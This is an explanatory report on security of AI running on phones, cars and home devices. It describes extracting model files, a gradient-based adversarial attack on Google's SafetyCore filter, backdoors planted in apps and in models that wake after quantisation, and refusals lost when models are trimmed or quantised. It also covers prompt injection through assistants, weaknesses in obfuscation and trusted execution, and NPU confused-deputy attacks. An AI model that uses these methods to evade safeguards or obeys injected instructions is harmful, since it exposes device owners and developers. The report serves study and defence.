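# On-device and edge AI security: how phones, vehicles and home devices could be attacked through AI or made to run it for attackers

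## What is on-device AI, and what changes when it leaves the data centre?

On-device AI is AI that runs on the user's own phone, laptop, car or television box rather than on a company's servers. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. A company usually trains the model in a data centre and then copies the file to the device. The device then does the inference, which means running the model to get an output, such as a suggested reply or a warning that someone has stepped into the road. Engineers call these machines edge devices because they sit at the outer end of a network. On-premise computing is a wider term that covers any computing on machines in the user's own home, vehicle or workplace.

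On-device AI overlaps with cloud AI. In guidance from July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, defines edge AI as AI that runs inference on or near the device where the data originates. It adds that the arrangement is often hybrid, with the device still depending on the cloud for new models, monitoring or help with tasks it cannot handle. *The Future of Consumer Edge-AI Computing* (Laskaridis, Venieris and colleagues, 2022) describes how consumer products at first sent all this work to the cloud, which reduced privacy and added delay. Manufacturers gradually moved it back to the device once they could put the main processor, a graphics processor and a neural processing unit (NPU, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models) on a single chip, known as a system on a chip.

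Moving AI from the data centre onto devices gives attackers some new options and removes others. They can attack the model on the device, use that model to target the device's owner, or take over the device and run their own AI on it.

### One request on a phone

Suppose the owner of an Android phone wants a summary of a recorded meeting while on a flight with no connection. The recorder app has no language model of its own, so it passes the transcript to AICore, an operating system service that manages one shared model, Gemini Nano, for all the apps that use it. Google's developer documentation describes AICore as isolated from most other software on the phone. It has no direct internet access, so its model downloads go through a separate open-source component, and it keeps no record of inputs or outputs.

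The model software, or runtime, then opens the model file, sets aside memory for intermediate results and assigns each piece of arithmetic to one of the processors. The transcript goes in as tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), treats the runtime as the last stage that software controls before the hardware takes over.

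The main processor, the graphics processor and the NPU all read the same main memory, and how fast they can read it largely determines how fast a model runs. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured models of one to seven billion weights on four recent phones. A phone can process many tokens of the prompt at once, and the NPU processes more than 1,400 a second. The phone then writes the answer one token at a time. The main processor is usually the fastest at this step, at up to 70 tokens a second, and the NPU is slower because it takes longer to fetch data from memory.

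A model with three billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. To shrink it, developers use quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, the same model takes up 1.5 gigabytes. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts a phone's main memory at 8 to 16 gigabytes, which the processor can read at about 60 gigabytes a second. If it has to read all 1.5 gigabytes of weights for every token, it can produce at most 40 tokens a second, or about 30 words, which is faster than people read. A data-centre graphics processor's memory delivers 1 to 3 terabytes a second, which is why the cloud can run far larger models for many people at once.

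When nobody is using the model, its weights are stored in flash, the phone's permanent storage. Flash is slow, at about 500 megabytes a second, so loading our 1.5-gigabyte model takes around three seconds. While the model runs, its weights are also in memory, so a thief could try to steal them from either place. Some phones have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that ordinary software cannot read. Depending on the design, all of the model, a few layers or none of it runs there. Some devices also offer attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software they are running.

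### Designed together, and open to change

These parts all depend on one another to some extent. A data-centre chip can handle calculations of almost any shape, but a phone's NPU works in blocks of fixed size, so developers have to compile the model for it beforehand, with the dimensions of every step already set. Huang, Sun and colleagues find that NPUs from Qualcomm, MediaTek and Apple all favour fixed dimensions, and explain this as a trade of flexibility for speed within a phone's limits on power and heat. Engineers therefore design the hardware and software together, fitting the model to the chip and building the chip to run such models.

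Apple's larger on-device model of 2026 has 20 billion weights, which even at four bits each would fill 10 gigabytes, most or all of a phone's memory. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts needed for a given request, between one and four billion weights. Flash is too slow to load new parts for every token, as other models of this kind would require, so Apple's model selects them once per prompt and changes the selection only occasionally while generating its response.

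Such tight fitting limits which phones can get new AI features. In August, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that only seven phones supported Gemini Nano 4, Google's newest AI model for phones, and that owners of older flagships could not count on a software update to bring them the features that need it. Tight fitting also affects security, because every phone of one design has the same chip, the same driver for that chip and often the same model file, and therefore the same flaws.

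Within the limits of the chip, a device's maker can still change what it does after the sale. Google's *About Android AICore* says that the AICore service downloads new versions of the model in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days, so that the phone can go back if the new one fails. A phone may gain the ability to spot scam messages this way, without any new hardware. App developers can add functions too. Google offers them a toolkit that converts and compiles models for the AI chip in its Pixel phones, with more than 100 ready-made models to start from.

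Whoever controls a device's updates controls what it does, whether that is the manufacturer or an intruder. An attacker who takes over a television box can use it to relay internet traffic one month and run a small language model the next, if it has enough memory.

### How many devices, and which models

Market researchers count devices that could run AI, which is easier than counting those that do. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) estimates that 36% of phones shipped in 2025 were capable of generative AI and forecasts 45% for 2026, or about 490 million of the 1.08 billion phones expected to ship that year. An earlier Counterpoint count put the running total above 500 million by the third quarter of 2025. But the company also sees a clear gap between phones that can run generative AI and phones whose owners regularly use it.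 Google's own figure is smaller and more concrete. In *Gemma 4*, a post for Android developers, McCullough (2026) reports that Gemini Nano is available on over 140 million devices.

The PC figures are uncertain because the forecasts have changed. Gartner (2025) projected 77.8 million AI PCs for 2025, 31% of the market, and a majority share in 2026. Memory prices then soared, and Gartner (2026) postponed the 50% mark to 2028. An "AI PC" is one with an NPU, but models can run without one. In June, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) described Gemma 4 12B, which runs on ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. The count of AI PCs therefore understates how many computers could host a model.

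In cars, AI mostly monitors the road. Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94% by 2035* (2026) puts the worldwide penetration of driver assistance and self-driving systems at 66% in 2025. China is further along. ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China’s New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026) reports that 87.4% of the country's electric and plug-in cars had Level 2-plus systems, which can drive hands-free in some conditions while the driver stays responsible. Because these figures cover everything from simple aids upwards, they give little indication of how many cars could run a language model.

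A few model families dominate. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights. It comes in two small versions for phones, E2B and E4B, and larger ones for computers. The Next Web (2026) noted that even the largest, with 31 billion weights, runs on consumer hardware once quantised. The small versions are also the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, so anyone can study a close relative of the model in a new Pixel without buying the phone. Apple has the 20-billion-weight model and a smaller one with three billion weights, both from a family it built with Google. Chinese phone makers use their own models in China and often Google's abroad.

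### Data centre and device compared

The table sets out what changes when a model moves from a company's servers to a device.

| | In the data centre | On the device |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The company that runs the service | Whoever has the device, as a copy in its storage |
| Who can see how people use the model? | The company, if it keeps logs | The owner, and often nobody else |
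| Who can patch or withdraw it? | The company, for everyone at once | The maker, while the device is supported and online; nobody, once people have downloaded open weights |
| Where does personal data go? | To the company's servers | Nowhere, unless an app or a hybrid service sends it on |
| How much does one breach expose? | Possibly the data of a great many users | One owner's data, though the same flaw may work on every similar device |

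Running AI on the device offers a large privacy gain. Huang, Zheng and colleagues give the example of an app that examines a photograph of someone's skin, judges whether a mole might be a melanoma and suggests a dermatologist. If the model runs on the phone, the photograph can stay there, whereas with a cloud model the patient has to trust the company, its staff and its security for as long as the photograph is stored. The law often limits such transfers in medicine and finance. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, argue that these limits prevent people from using cloud AI in some settings, so a local model may be their only lawful option.

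Working offline matters just as much to some users. A traveller can translate a sign without a signal. A blind person can have the phone describe a picture, as Google's accessibility app TalkBack does using Gemini Nano. A car that is about to hit something has to react without waiting for a server.

Still, the promise of on-device processing applies to particular functions, not to the whole phone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that many edge devices come with cloud services switched on by default, and that edge AI does not guarantee privacy. Apple sends its most demanding requests to servers and says that nobody stores or shares the data. An owner who reads "on-device" on the box may not know which requests leave the device.

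The privacy that on-device AI gives legitimate users also protects criminals. A cloud company can notice that an account is producing thousands of fraudulent emails and close it, but nobody can notice this on a phone whose AI service deliberately keeps no records. Google builds safety filters into AICore, so the phone's own model has some safeguards, but someone who runs an open-weight model with software of their own choosing can leave such filters out.

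The biggest disadvantage of devices is that they are harder to patch. A company can fix a fault in its servers in one place, but a fix for devices has to reach each one. A new Pixel will probably get it overnight, but other devices are less likely to. Dana Neustadter of the chip-design company Synopsys, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks*, says that outside the data centre there is mostly no professional IT staff to guard the perimeter. Synopsys sells security components for chips and so has an interest in saying this, but it is hard to dispute for a household with a doorbell camera and a television box. Gartner also expects high prices to lengthen the life of consumers' PCs by 20% by the end of 2026, and warns that this adds to the security problem.

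The surveys describe the size of a breach differently because they consider different victims. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that local inference narrows the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can try to get in) to the device. Huang, Zheng and colleagues say that it adds new attack surfaces, because the model is now in the user's hands. For the owner of the mole photograph, a single phone is a smaller and less tempting target than a server with a million such photographs, but the company that trained the model could have it stolen from any phone sold. The risk of bulk attacks depends on how many devices share one flaw and how easily a program can exploit it on all of them.

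### Three threats

In an attack on the device's AI, the attacker copies or alters the model itself. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a road-sign recogniser in which an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger. The system reads signs correctly unless they carry the attacker's mark. The next section covers how well attacks on the model work in practice.

An attack through the AI exploits the model's position inside the device. In prompt injection, the best-known form, the attacker hides instructions in a message, picture or sound, and an assistant that processes it obeys them as if they came from the owner. This doesn't change the model's weights. The harm comes from what the assistant is allowed to access or control, such as the owner's mail or front-door lock. Flaws in the software that drives the AI chip also belong in this category, since they may let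 an attacker bypass the operating system's protections.

In the remaining case, the attacker supplies the AI model and uses the device for its processor, electricity and home internet address. The device's own AI hardly matters, and the device may not have any. Criminals already take over large numbers of home devices for other purposes. They group them into botnets, which they control without the owners' knowledge, and often rent them out as residential proxies, which make other people's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Running an attacker's AI would be a new use for these botnets.

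Research covers these threats unevenly. Huang, Zheng and colleagues sort attacks on mobile AI into five categories, all of which concern the model already on the device, and add that many of these attacks depend on strong assumptions about what the attacker can access. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of the attack papers in their review, and half of the defence papers, deal with threats to the developer's intellectual property, such as model theft. About a third of the attack papers cover inputs made to fool a model, but none of the defence papers do. Defenders seem to have worked hardest on protecting what companies could lose. Neither survey has a category for captured devices that host an attacker's own model, so evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, chiefly speed measurements and records of real botnets.

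It also matters whether a person is directing the AI. A criminal who loads a language model onto ten thousand hijacked devices and has them write fraudulent messages is directing it. A program whose model picks the next target by itself, with nobody supervising, is acting without direction for as long as that lasts. An AI worm, which copies itself from machine to machine and uses a model to choose how to attack each one, would also be acting without direction, even if a person released it. Evidence that criminals direct AI on hijacked devices does not show that AI is acting there without direction. Neustadter imagines that language models might one day set their own goals, but thinks this is several technology generations away. That is a guess by someone in the industry, and the measurements above neither support nor contradict it.

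### The argument, step by step

The case for worrying about captured devices runs in four steps. Each needs its own evidence.

1. *Everyday devices can run useful models.* For good phones this is settled. But all four phones that Cai and colleagues tested had 16 gigabytes of memory, and Counterpoint Research finds generative AI mostly in phones that cost more than $400 wholesale, because the weights take up so much memory. Botnets also feed on cheap boxes and cameras. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* goes some way towards closing the gap, since it brings the model to the Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. What the step needs is speed and quality measured on the hardware that attackers really hold, on tasks that they would really want done.

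2. *Many devices share the same flaws, and patches reach them late.* Common chips and common models make this plausible, and the Canadian guidance lists delayed patching among the risks of edge AI. Plausible is not the same as measured. The evidence to look for is a count of devices with a given flaw, and the time between the release of a fix and its arrival on most of them.

3. *No operator can see or stop what runs on them.* As it stands this is too strong. Nobody reads the prompts, true. Phone makers can still push updates, internet providers can see odd traffic, and an owner may wonder why an idle phone is hot and its battery flat. A television box plugged into the wall gives fewer hints. Here the useful evidence is how long real captures last before somebody notices, and what happens when the authorities try to shut them down.

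4. *So captured devices could host malicious AI.* If the other steps hold, this follows, but only as a possibility. It does not follow that anyone would bother. An attacker can also rent a server or steal access to somebody's cloud account, and would get a faster machine and a better model that way. To go from "could" to "will" takes a comparison of costs, or better still a botnet caught doing it.

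The first step is the most likely to get stronger by itself. Laskaridis and colleagues propose that households share one powerful AI accelerator in a hub, possibly built into the router or television, instead of having an AI processor in every gadget. There are good reasons to do this, including reducing waste and keeping data in the home. But if manufacturers took up the idea, the best AI hardware in the house would be in a box that is always on, always connected and seldom looked at.

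## Can the models stored on a device be copied or altered?

Models stored on a device are often easy to copy. They can also be altered, though this is much harder on someone else's device than on one's own. A phone that runs a model offline must store all of the model's weights, and the phone's owner can search its storage, take control of its operating system and watch its memory while the model runs. An attacker can therefore buy the same phone, or install the same app on one they already have, and study their copy for as long as they like without breaking into anyone else's phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider attacks that start this way more practical than those that depend on controlling what a victim's camera or microphone picks up.

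Google's Gemini Nano model has already been copied from the Chrome browser. Chrome downloads the model to desktop computers by default, as a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). A user called wave-on-discord posted a copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The site lists two other models made from that copy.

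An attacker who has a copy of the model can use it without paying, search for inputs that fool it, build a corrupted version to pass on to others, or try to work out what data the developer trained it on. The evidence for these four uses varies a lot.

### Copying the model

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024, reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues) examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking the model file out of the app's installation package worked for 49% of the models. More sophisticated methods, such as reading the model from memory or inferring it from side effects like timing, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

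A thief can reuse a model without understanding its file. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app needed to run the model and writes scripts to reuse them, which helps to get past restrictions such as licence checks. The researchers used it to run the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps for their own purposes.

Copying a model mostly harms its developer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *TZ-LLM* that a proprietary language model may cost millions of dollars to develop. The phone's owner loses nothing directly, since the copied file doesn't contain their messages or photographs. If the model is open-weight, like Gemma 4, there is no secret to steal because its weights are already public. Owners are at risk when an attacker uses the copy to practise attacks.

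### Inputs that fool a model

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes the model get it wrong. In a picture, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. To find one, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, f is the model and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker makes the loss as large as possible, which is the opposite of what training does. The bound ε limits how much any one number in the picture can change, which keeps the alteration faint.

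Having the weights makes this much easier, because the attacker can then calculate the gradient, which gives a slope gᵢ for each number in the picture. The slope is how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Changing each number by a small amount δᵢ raises the loss by about the sum of all the gᵢδᵢ. Within the bound, the attacker can raise the loss most by moving every number by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so even if ε is only a hundredth of the brightness range, the combined changes can make the model give a wrong answer. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind, recalculating the gradient after each one and cutting any change larger than ε back to ε.

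Without the weights, an attacker has to probe the model with many inputs, or train a substitute and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked models from real Android apps and succeeded 89% of the time with the weights and 10% without, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. The gap isn't always so wide. Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded the answers of ten real apps, trained substitutes on those answers and fooled the original models 67% of the time.

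Models on phones present attackers with two small obstacles. Their file formats usually leave out what is needed to calculate gradients, and quantisation has rounded the weights to whole numbers. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why neither protects the model. The file has to include a scale s and a zero point z, which convert each stored whole number q back into an approximate weight, w ≈ s(q − z). With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, for example, a stored 47 becomes 0.74. Converting every weight this way gives the attacker a close copy that ordinary research software can handle.

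### The SafetyCore study

Guyomard and colleagues carried out all of these steps against SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. SafetyCore lets other apps check pictures for sensitive content such as nudity, though only Google Messages used it at the time of the study. When the model classifies a picture as explicit, Messages blurs it and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone so that private pictures don't have to go to a server.

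The researchers, who all work at the French company Skyld AI, used a Pixel 6 running Android 15. They found the model, unencrypted, among the files that SafetyCore had downloaded, and converted it into a form they could attack. The converted model behaved much like the original. To work out what its four outputs meant, they fed it explicit and harmless pictures. Some outputs rose above 0.5 only for the explicit ones. This and the model's structure were enough to infer a suitable loss function. The attack program took fewer than 30 lines of code.

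They then altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android device. The extracted model classified all three as explicit, and Google Messages blurred them. The same method should also get an explicit picture past the filter, but the researchers chose not to show this for ethical reasons. They also tried and failed to use the model to reconstruct the kind of pictures that Google had trained it on.

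The researchers conclude that, because all Android devices share the model, an attacker can "fully bypass the filtering capabilities, regardless of the input". Three pictures are too few to support that conclusion. The study also gives no success rate, covers one version of the model and demonstrates only false alarms. The researchers had to resize the pictures to fit the model and save them without compression, because compression would have removed part of the change. The attack might therefore work less well through an app that compresses images.

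Still, three people outside Google took a model from a phone and made the filter on a receiving device give wrong results, with no access to that device beyond sending it pictures in a message. Google could release a new model, and the old pictures might stop working. But if the new file were equally unprotected, the attacker could extract it too.

### Tampering, and recovering training data

To change how a model behaves on someone else's phone, an attacker has to get an altered version onto it, which is harder than making one. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) developed DeepPayload, which adds a small trigger detector to a finished model without retraining it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 54 of 116 Android apps and that the detector recognised its trigger up to 93.5% of the time. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead altered the code that resizes, rotates or otherwise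 prepares pictures for the model. This compromised 82% of 320 apps, and encrypting the model's weights would not have stopped it.

Both attacks rely on the victim installing a doctored app, perhaps from an unofficial app store. An attacker who can arrange that may find other attacks more profitable than making an app misread pictures. The supply chain is a more worrying route. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a backdoor, developed by Ma and colleagues, that stays inactive until a developer quantises the full-precision model to 8 bits. A developer could download such a model, find nothing wrong in testing, quantise it and ship the backdoor to every customer.

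Tampering with a model can also drain the battery faster. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained models to do unnecessary computation, which raised battery consumption by 14 to 21% on two Snapdragon phone chips without reducing accuracy.

The evidence that attackers can recover training data from a model on a phone is much weaker. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and model inversion tries to reconstruct what the data looked like. The two privacy attacks that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cover both relied on access that a phone thief wouldn't have. In one, a server that was coordinating devices as they trained a shared model matched activity data to the person it came from with up to 92% accuracy. In the other, researchers reconstructed pictures from the partly processed data that a device sends to the cloud when the two share the processing.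 The SafetyCore researchers tried to recover training data from a finished model taken from a phone, but they failed.

### Which attacks lack defences

Defence research has concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues sorted 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers by the main threat that each concerns, although their counts for the defence papers add up to only 43:

| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
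|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical leaks, such as timing | 2 | 3 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or slowing the device | 1 | 0 |

The 27 papers on theft make up 61% of the defences, more than the "half" stated in the review's abstract. The zeros may be undercounts, because they cover only peer-reviewed papers found in two searches of one database. Defences against adversarial inputs do exist for AI models in general. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers include such inputs in the training data, but it often makes the model worse at its normal task.

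Huang, Zheng and colleagues count obfuscation, which disguises the model's weights and structure, as a defence against adversarial inputs as well as theft. This is partly justified, because an attacker who can't read the weights can't calculate the gradient directly. But obfuscation only hides the model's weaknesses, so anyone who gets past it can fool the model as easily as before.

### Safeguards lost in trimming

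A model can also lose its safeguards without an attacker, when developers trim it to fit a small device. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, studied one form of this in models that answer questions about pictures. These models have an image encoder, which processes the picture in a series of layers and passes the result to a language model. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the open-weight model the researchers tested most, has 24 layers. To save time, a developer can take the result from an earlier layer and skip the rest, which engineers call an early exit. But the model's safety training used only the result from the usual late layer.

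Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, paired harmless pictures with harmful questions. In their examples, the complete model refused to explain how to make a bomb, but began to explain when run with an early exit. They then retrained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding safe answers when it used the earlier layer.

Bernstein (2025), in the university's own account, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, says that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions. In two of the paper's three tests, however, it still gave harmful answers about 40% of the time. Averaged over exits from all layers, the rate of harmful answers fell from 64.6% to 38.0% on the team's own 100 combinations of question and picture, from 50.6% to 10.5% on a second set of questions, and from 62.7% to 42.4% on a third. These figures are all for models with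 early exits, before and after retraining, so they don't show how much harm the trimming itself caused.

The highest rates of harmful answers also come from models too inaccurate to be useful in a product. With exits from the first eight layers, 75.4% of answers in the first test were harmful before the repair, but the model answered only about 25% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly. With exits from the last eight layers, it answered 74% correctly, and 48.5% of its answers in the harmful test were still harmful. The 48.5% figure is more relevant to a real product, although the experiments ran on workstation graphics cards with the language model at full size.

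More recent work has trimmed the language model itself. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small language models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, depending on the model family, and 29% to 51% after layers were removed. How much of this behaviour retraining restored depended on the model family and the examples used. A model from the open-weight Qwen family refused 97% of unsafe requests before trimming. Retraining with safety examples restored this behaviour, while a method that left them out produced a model that refused 50%. That model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, 6% compared with 51%.

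Quantisation has less consistent effects. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that refused a dangerous request at 16 bits per weight and answered it in full at four. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that quantisation can also strengthen refusals, and that moderate four-bit compression sometimes leaves a model at least as trustworthy as before. Developers therefore can't assume that safety test results for the original model apply to the quantised version on a phone.

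### How well the protections hold up

Encryption is the obvious way to protect a stored model. SecuRing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* explains that Apple makes it optional for app developers. If a developer ships the model unencrypted, people can extract it from the app. If the developer has Apple's tools encrypt it, the key is placed on Apple's server and the device downloads the key from there.

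Encryption protects the file in storage, but the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the device must at some point hold both the key and the decrypted model. Someone who controls the device often doesn't need to find the key, because they can let the app decrypt the model and then copy it from memory. Guyomard and colleagues point out that most of the software that runs these models is open source, so it is fairly easy to find the function that loads them. Unusual software or custom encryption makes this harder, which may partly explain why copying from memory so often failed on real apps. Encryption adds little delay. On the test board that Wang and colleagues used, decrypting 8 gigabytes of weights took 0.9 seconds.

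Obfuscating a model slows it only slightly but uses more memory. Zhou, Gao and colleagues built a tool called ModelObfuscator, which renames parts of a model, hides its weights and adds misleading connections. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, it slows the model by about 1% and uses about 20% more memory. Its developers later found that an attacker could get around it by watching the app run. With their next tool, DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.5% of the weights instead of 98.8%, but the model used 28% more memory. An obfuscated model must still produce the right answers, so the information needed to produce them is somewhere on the device.

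A trusted execution environment offers stronger protection because even the operating system can't read what is inside it. On phones it is usually TrustZone, a feature of processors based on Arm's designs. But manufacturers built these protected areas for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint, and running a language model is a much larger job. Wang and colleagues first tried the straightforward approach of running a model with eight billion weights inside the protected area. Setting up the protected memory and loading the model added 11.6 seconds before the first word of the answer. Without the NPU, the main processor then took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens.

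Their own system, TZ-LLM, starts calculating while the rest of the model is still loading, and lets the protected area use the NPU temporarily. Compared with a similar system without the protection, the first word took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to appear on average, depending on the model and task, and the rest of the answer came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. Most users would probably accept these delays. But TZ-LLM is a prototype, and it isn't designed to stop physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing. TrustZone doesn't require the device to encrypt its memory, so someone with physical access to the device might still read the weights from the memory chips. Huang, Zheng and colleagues add that no protected system of this kind is yet widely used on phones.

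Other designs do a small part of the work in the protected area and give disguised weights to the ordinary graphics processor, which does the heavy arithmetic. Suppose W is a table of weights and X is the input. The protected area sends out a disguised table W̃, the graphics processor returns XW̃, and the protected area converts this into the real result, XW. A very secure disguise would add a table of random numbers R to the weights, so that W̃ = W + R. But the protected area would then have to calculate XR and subtract it, which is as much work as calculating XW. Practical designs therefore use disguises that take less computation to reverse, such as shuffling the columns of the table or multiplying each column by a secret number.

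*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a weakness these disguises share. Each column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows and multiplying changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. If the developer started from a public model, as many do, the arrows point in similar directions to those in the public version, so the attacker can match them up. Some designs add further masks, which the attack removes by comparing several disguised copies and then training the result on a small amount of data.

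An attack by Zhou, Li and colleagues produced accurate copies of models protected by several published designs, including ArrowCloak, which was made to stop an earlier attack that compared directions. Two months before Zhou and Li's paper, Huang, Zheng and colleagues had listed ArrowCloak as a defence with an overhead of 46%. Zhou, Li and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which made the stolen copies on average no better than those an attacker could make by querying the model from outside. They tested it only against their existing attack, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

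If these defenses fail, a watermark can help a developer prove that a rival's model is a stolen copy. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that the THEMIS tool could add one to the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google's store. A watermark may help the developer in court, but it doesn't help a phone owner whose filter has stopped working.

### What a stolen or fooled model does not give

Copying or fooling a model does not by itself give an attacker control of the device. A stolen copy runs on the attacker's own computer, and the phone it came from keeps working as before. A picture that fools SafetyCore is wrongly blurred or left unblurred, but it doesn't let the sender read the recipient's messages or install anything. Huang, Zheng and colleagues similarly write that, in mobile AI generally, having the model doesn't mean an attacker can choose what a victim's phone feeds into it or change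 the victim's copy.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on what the rest of the device does with it. A needless blur is a nuisance, but a face-recognition model that accepts the wrong face could let a thief into a bank account. The thief still gets only what that check protects. Taking over the whole device requires another weakness, such as a flaw in the software that drives the AI chip, or an assistant that has permission to act and follows instructions hidden in a message.

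## Can the AI chip be used to get past the operating system's protections?

On many devices, an attacker can use the AI chip (NPU) to get past the operating system's protections, but they usually need to be running an app there already. The NPU reads and writes the same memory as the main processor, but the checks that stop one app from accessing another's data apply only to the main processor. Unless the designers add an equally strict check for the NPU, an app may be able to use it to access data that the operating system would otherwise block.

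### How the operating system keeps apps apart

A phone may have dozens of apps open, with all their data in the same memory chips. The operating system divides this memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes each, so 8 gigabytes makes about two million pages. Each app uses its own page numbers, never the real ones. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a page table for each app that converts the app's numbers into real ones.

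Suppose a banking app and a torch app each read their own page 5. The banking app's table might convert this to real page 81,200, and the torch app's to real page 1,350,000. No entry in the torch app's table leads to real page 81,200, so the torch app can't read it. The main processor applies the table at every access. If it finds no valid entry, it blocks the access and hands control to the kernel, which usually shuts the app down. The torch app can't edit its own table, because the kernel keeps the tables in pages that apps can't write to.

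Chip designers give the NPU direct memory access because the main processor would have little time for anything else if it had to pass along all the weights for every token. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which the security consultancy NCC Group wrote for Google, describes direct memory access as a device moving data to and from memory without going through the main processor. These transfers also skip the main processor's page tables.

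A separate unit between the NPU and the memory, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), can check the NPU's memory accesses against a table of the pages it may use. If a device has no IOMMU, or the driver gives the NPU too much access, the NPU can reach pages it doesn't need. Even a table that lists only the pages the NPU needs may restrict the NPU as a whole without limiting each app to its own share of those pages.

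### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A hotel porter with a master key is one if he fetches things from whatever room number a guest writes on a slip. The porter is honest and the key works as intended, but a guest who writes down someone else's room number gets that person's luggage. Here the guest is an app, the porter is the NPU, and the room numbers are memory addresses.

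Danduri and Machiry (2026) describe *Speed Kills* as the first in-depth study of such attacks through AI accelerators, which include NPUs and similar chips. In slides of the same title, Danduri traces a request from an app to the chip. The app loads a model and an input, such as a picture. The chip maker's software turns the request into a list of commands, which include the addresses of the data. The NPU's driver, a part of the kernel, submits the list, and the NPU carries it out.

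The weakness comes from shortcuts that reduce the time spent checking and copying data in the kernel. Makers let the app, the kernel and the NPU share memory, and let the app prepare as much of the work as possible. Some also open whole regions of memory to the NPU instead of granting access page by page. In those designs, all apps share one set of NPU page tables, and nothing in the NPU links a command to the app that sent it. If a malicious app's command contains an address in a banking app's memory, the NPU processes the command as it would any other.

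Blocking access to the kernel's own memory would help, but Danduri points out that apps could still interfere with one another. For example, a malicious app might copy another app's decrypted model from memory.

### What the study found on seven accelerators

Danduri and Machiry examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. Much of the software is closed, so they built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a language model to help work out how each accelerator handles memory. The tool uses both the software's code and observations of it running. They concluded that confused-deputy attacks were feasible on six of the seven accelerators. In the worst case, an ordinary app could make the accelerator perform operations reserved for the kernel.

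The attacker needs control of an app that can use the accelerator. This could be a malicious app that the owner installed or a legitimate one that the attacker took over through another flaw. The second possibility makes the condition easier to meet. For its initial access, the demonstration in Danduri's slides required a bug that corrupts just four bytes of an app's memory.

By the researchers' own count, the problem affects more than 128 system-on-a-chip designs and more than 100 million devices. These figures measure how widespread the affected chips are, not how many devices an attacker could easily reach. A smart camera that runs only its maker's software may contain one of the chips, but an attacker would have to break into the camera some other way before exploiting the NPU. On many simple devices, the main program already has full privileges, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't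 need the NPU.

The study is also better evidence about cameras, robots, industrial equipment and TV boxes than about phones, because the seven makers don't include Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek or Samsung, which design the processors in most phones.

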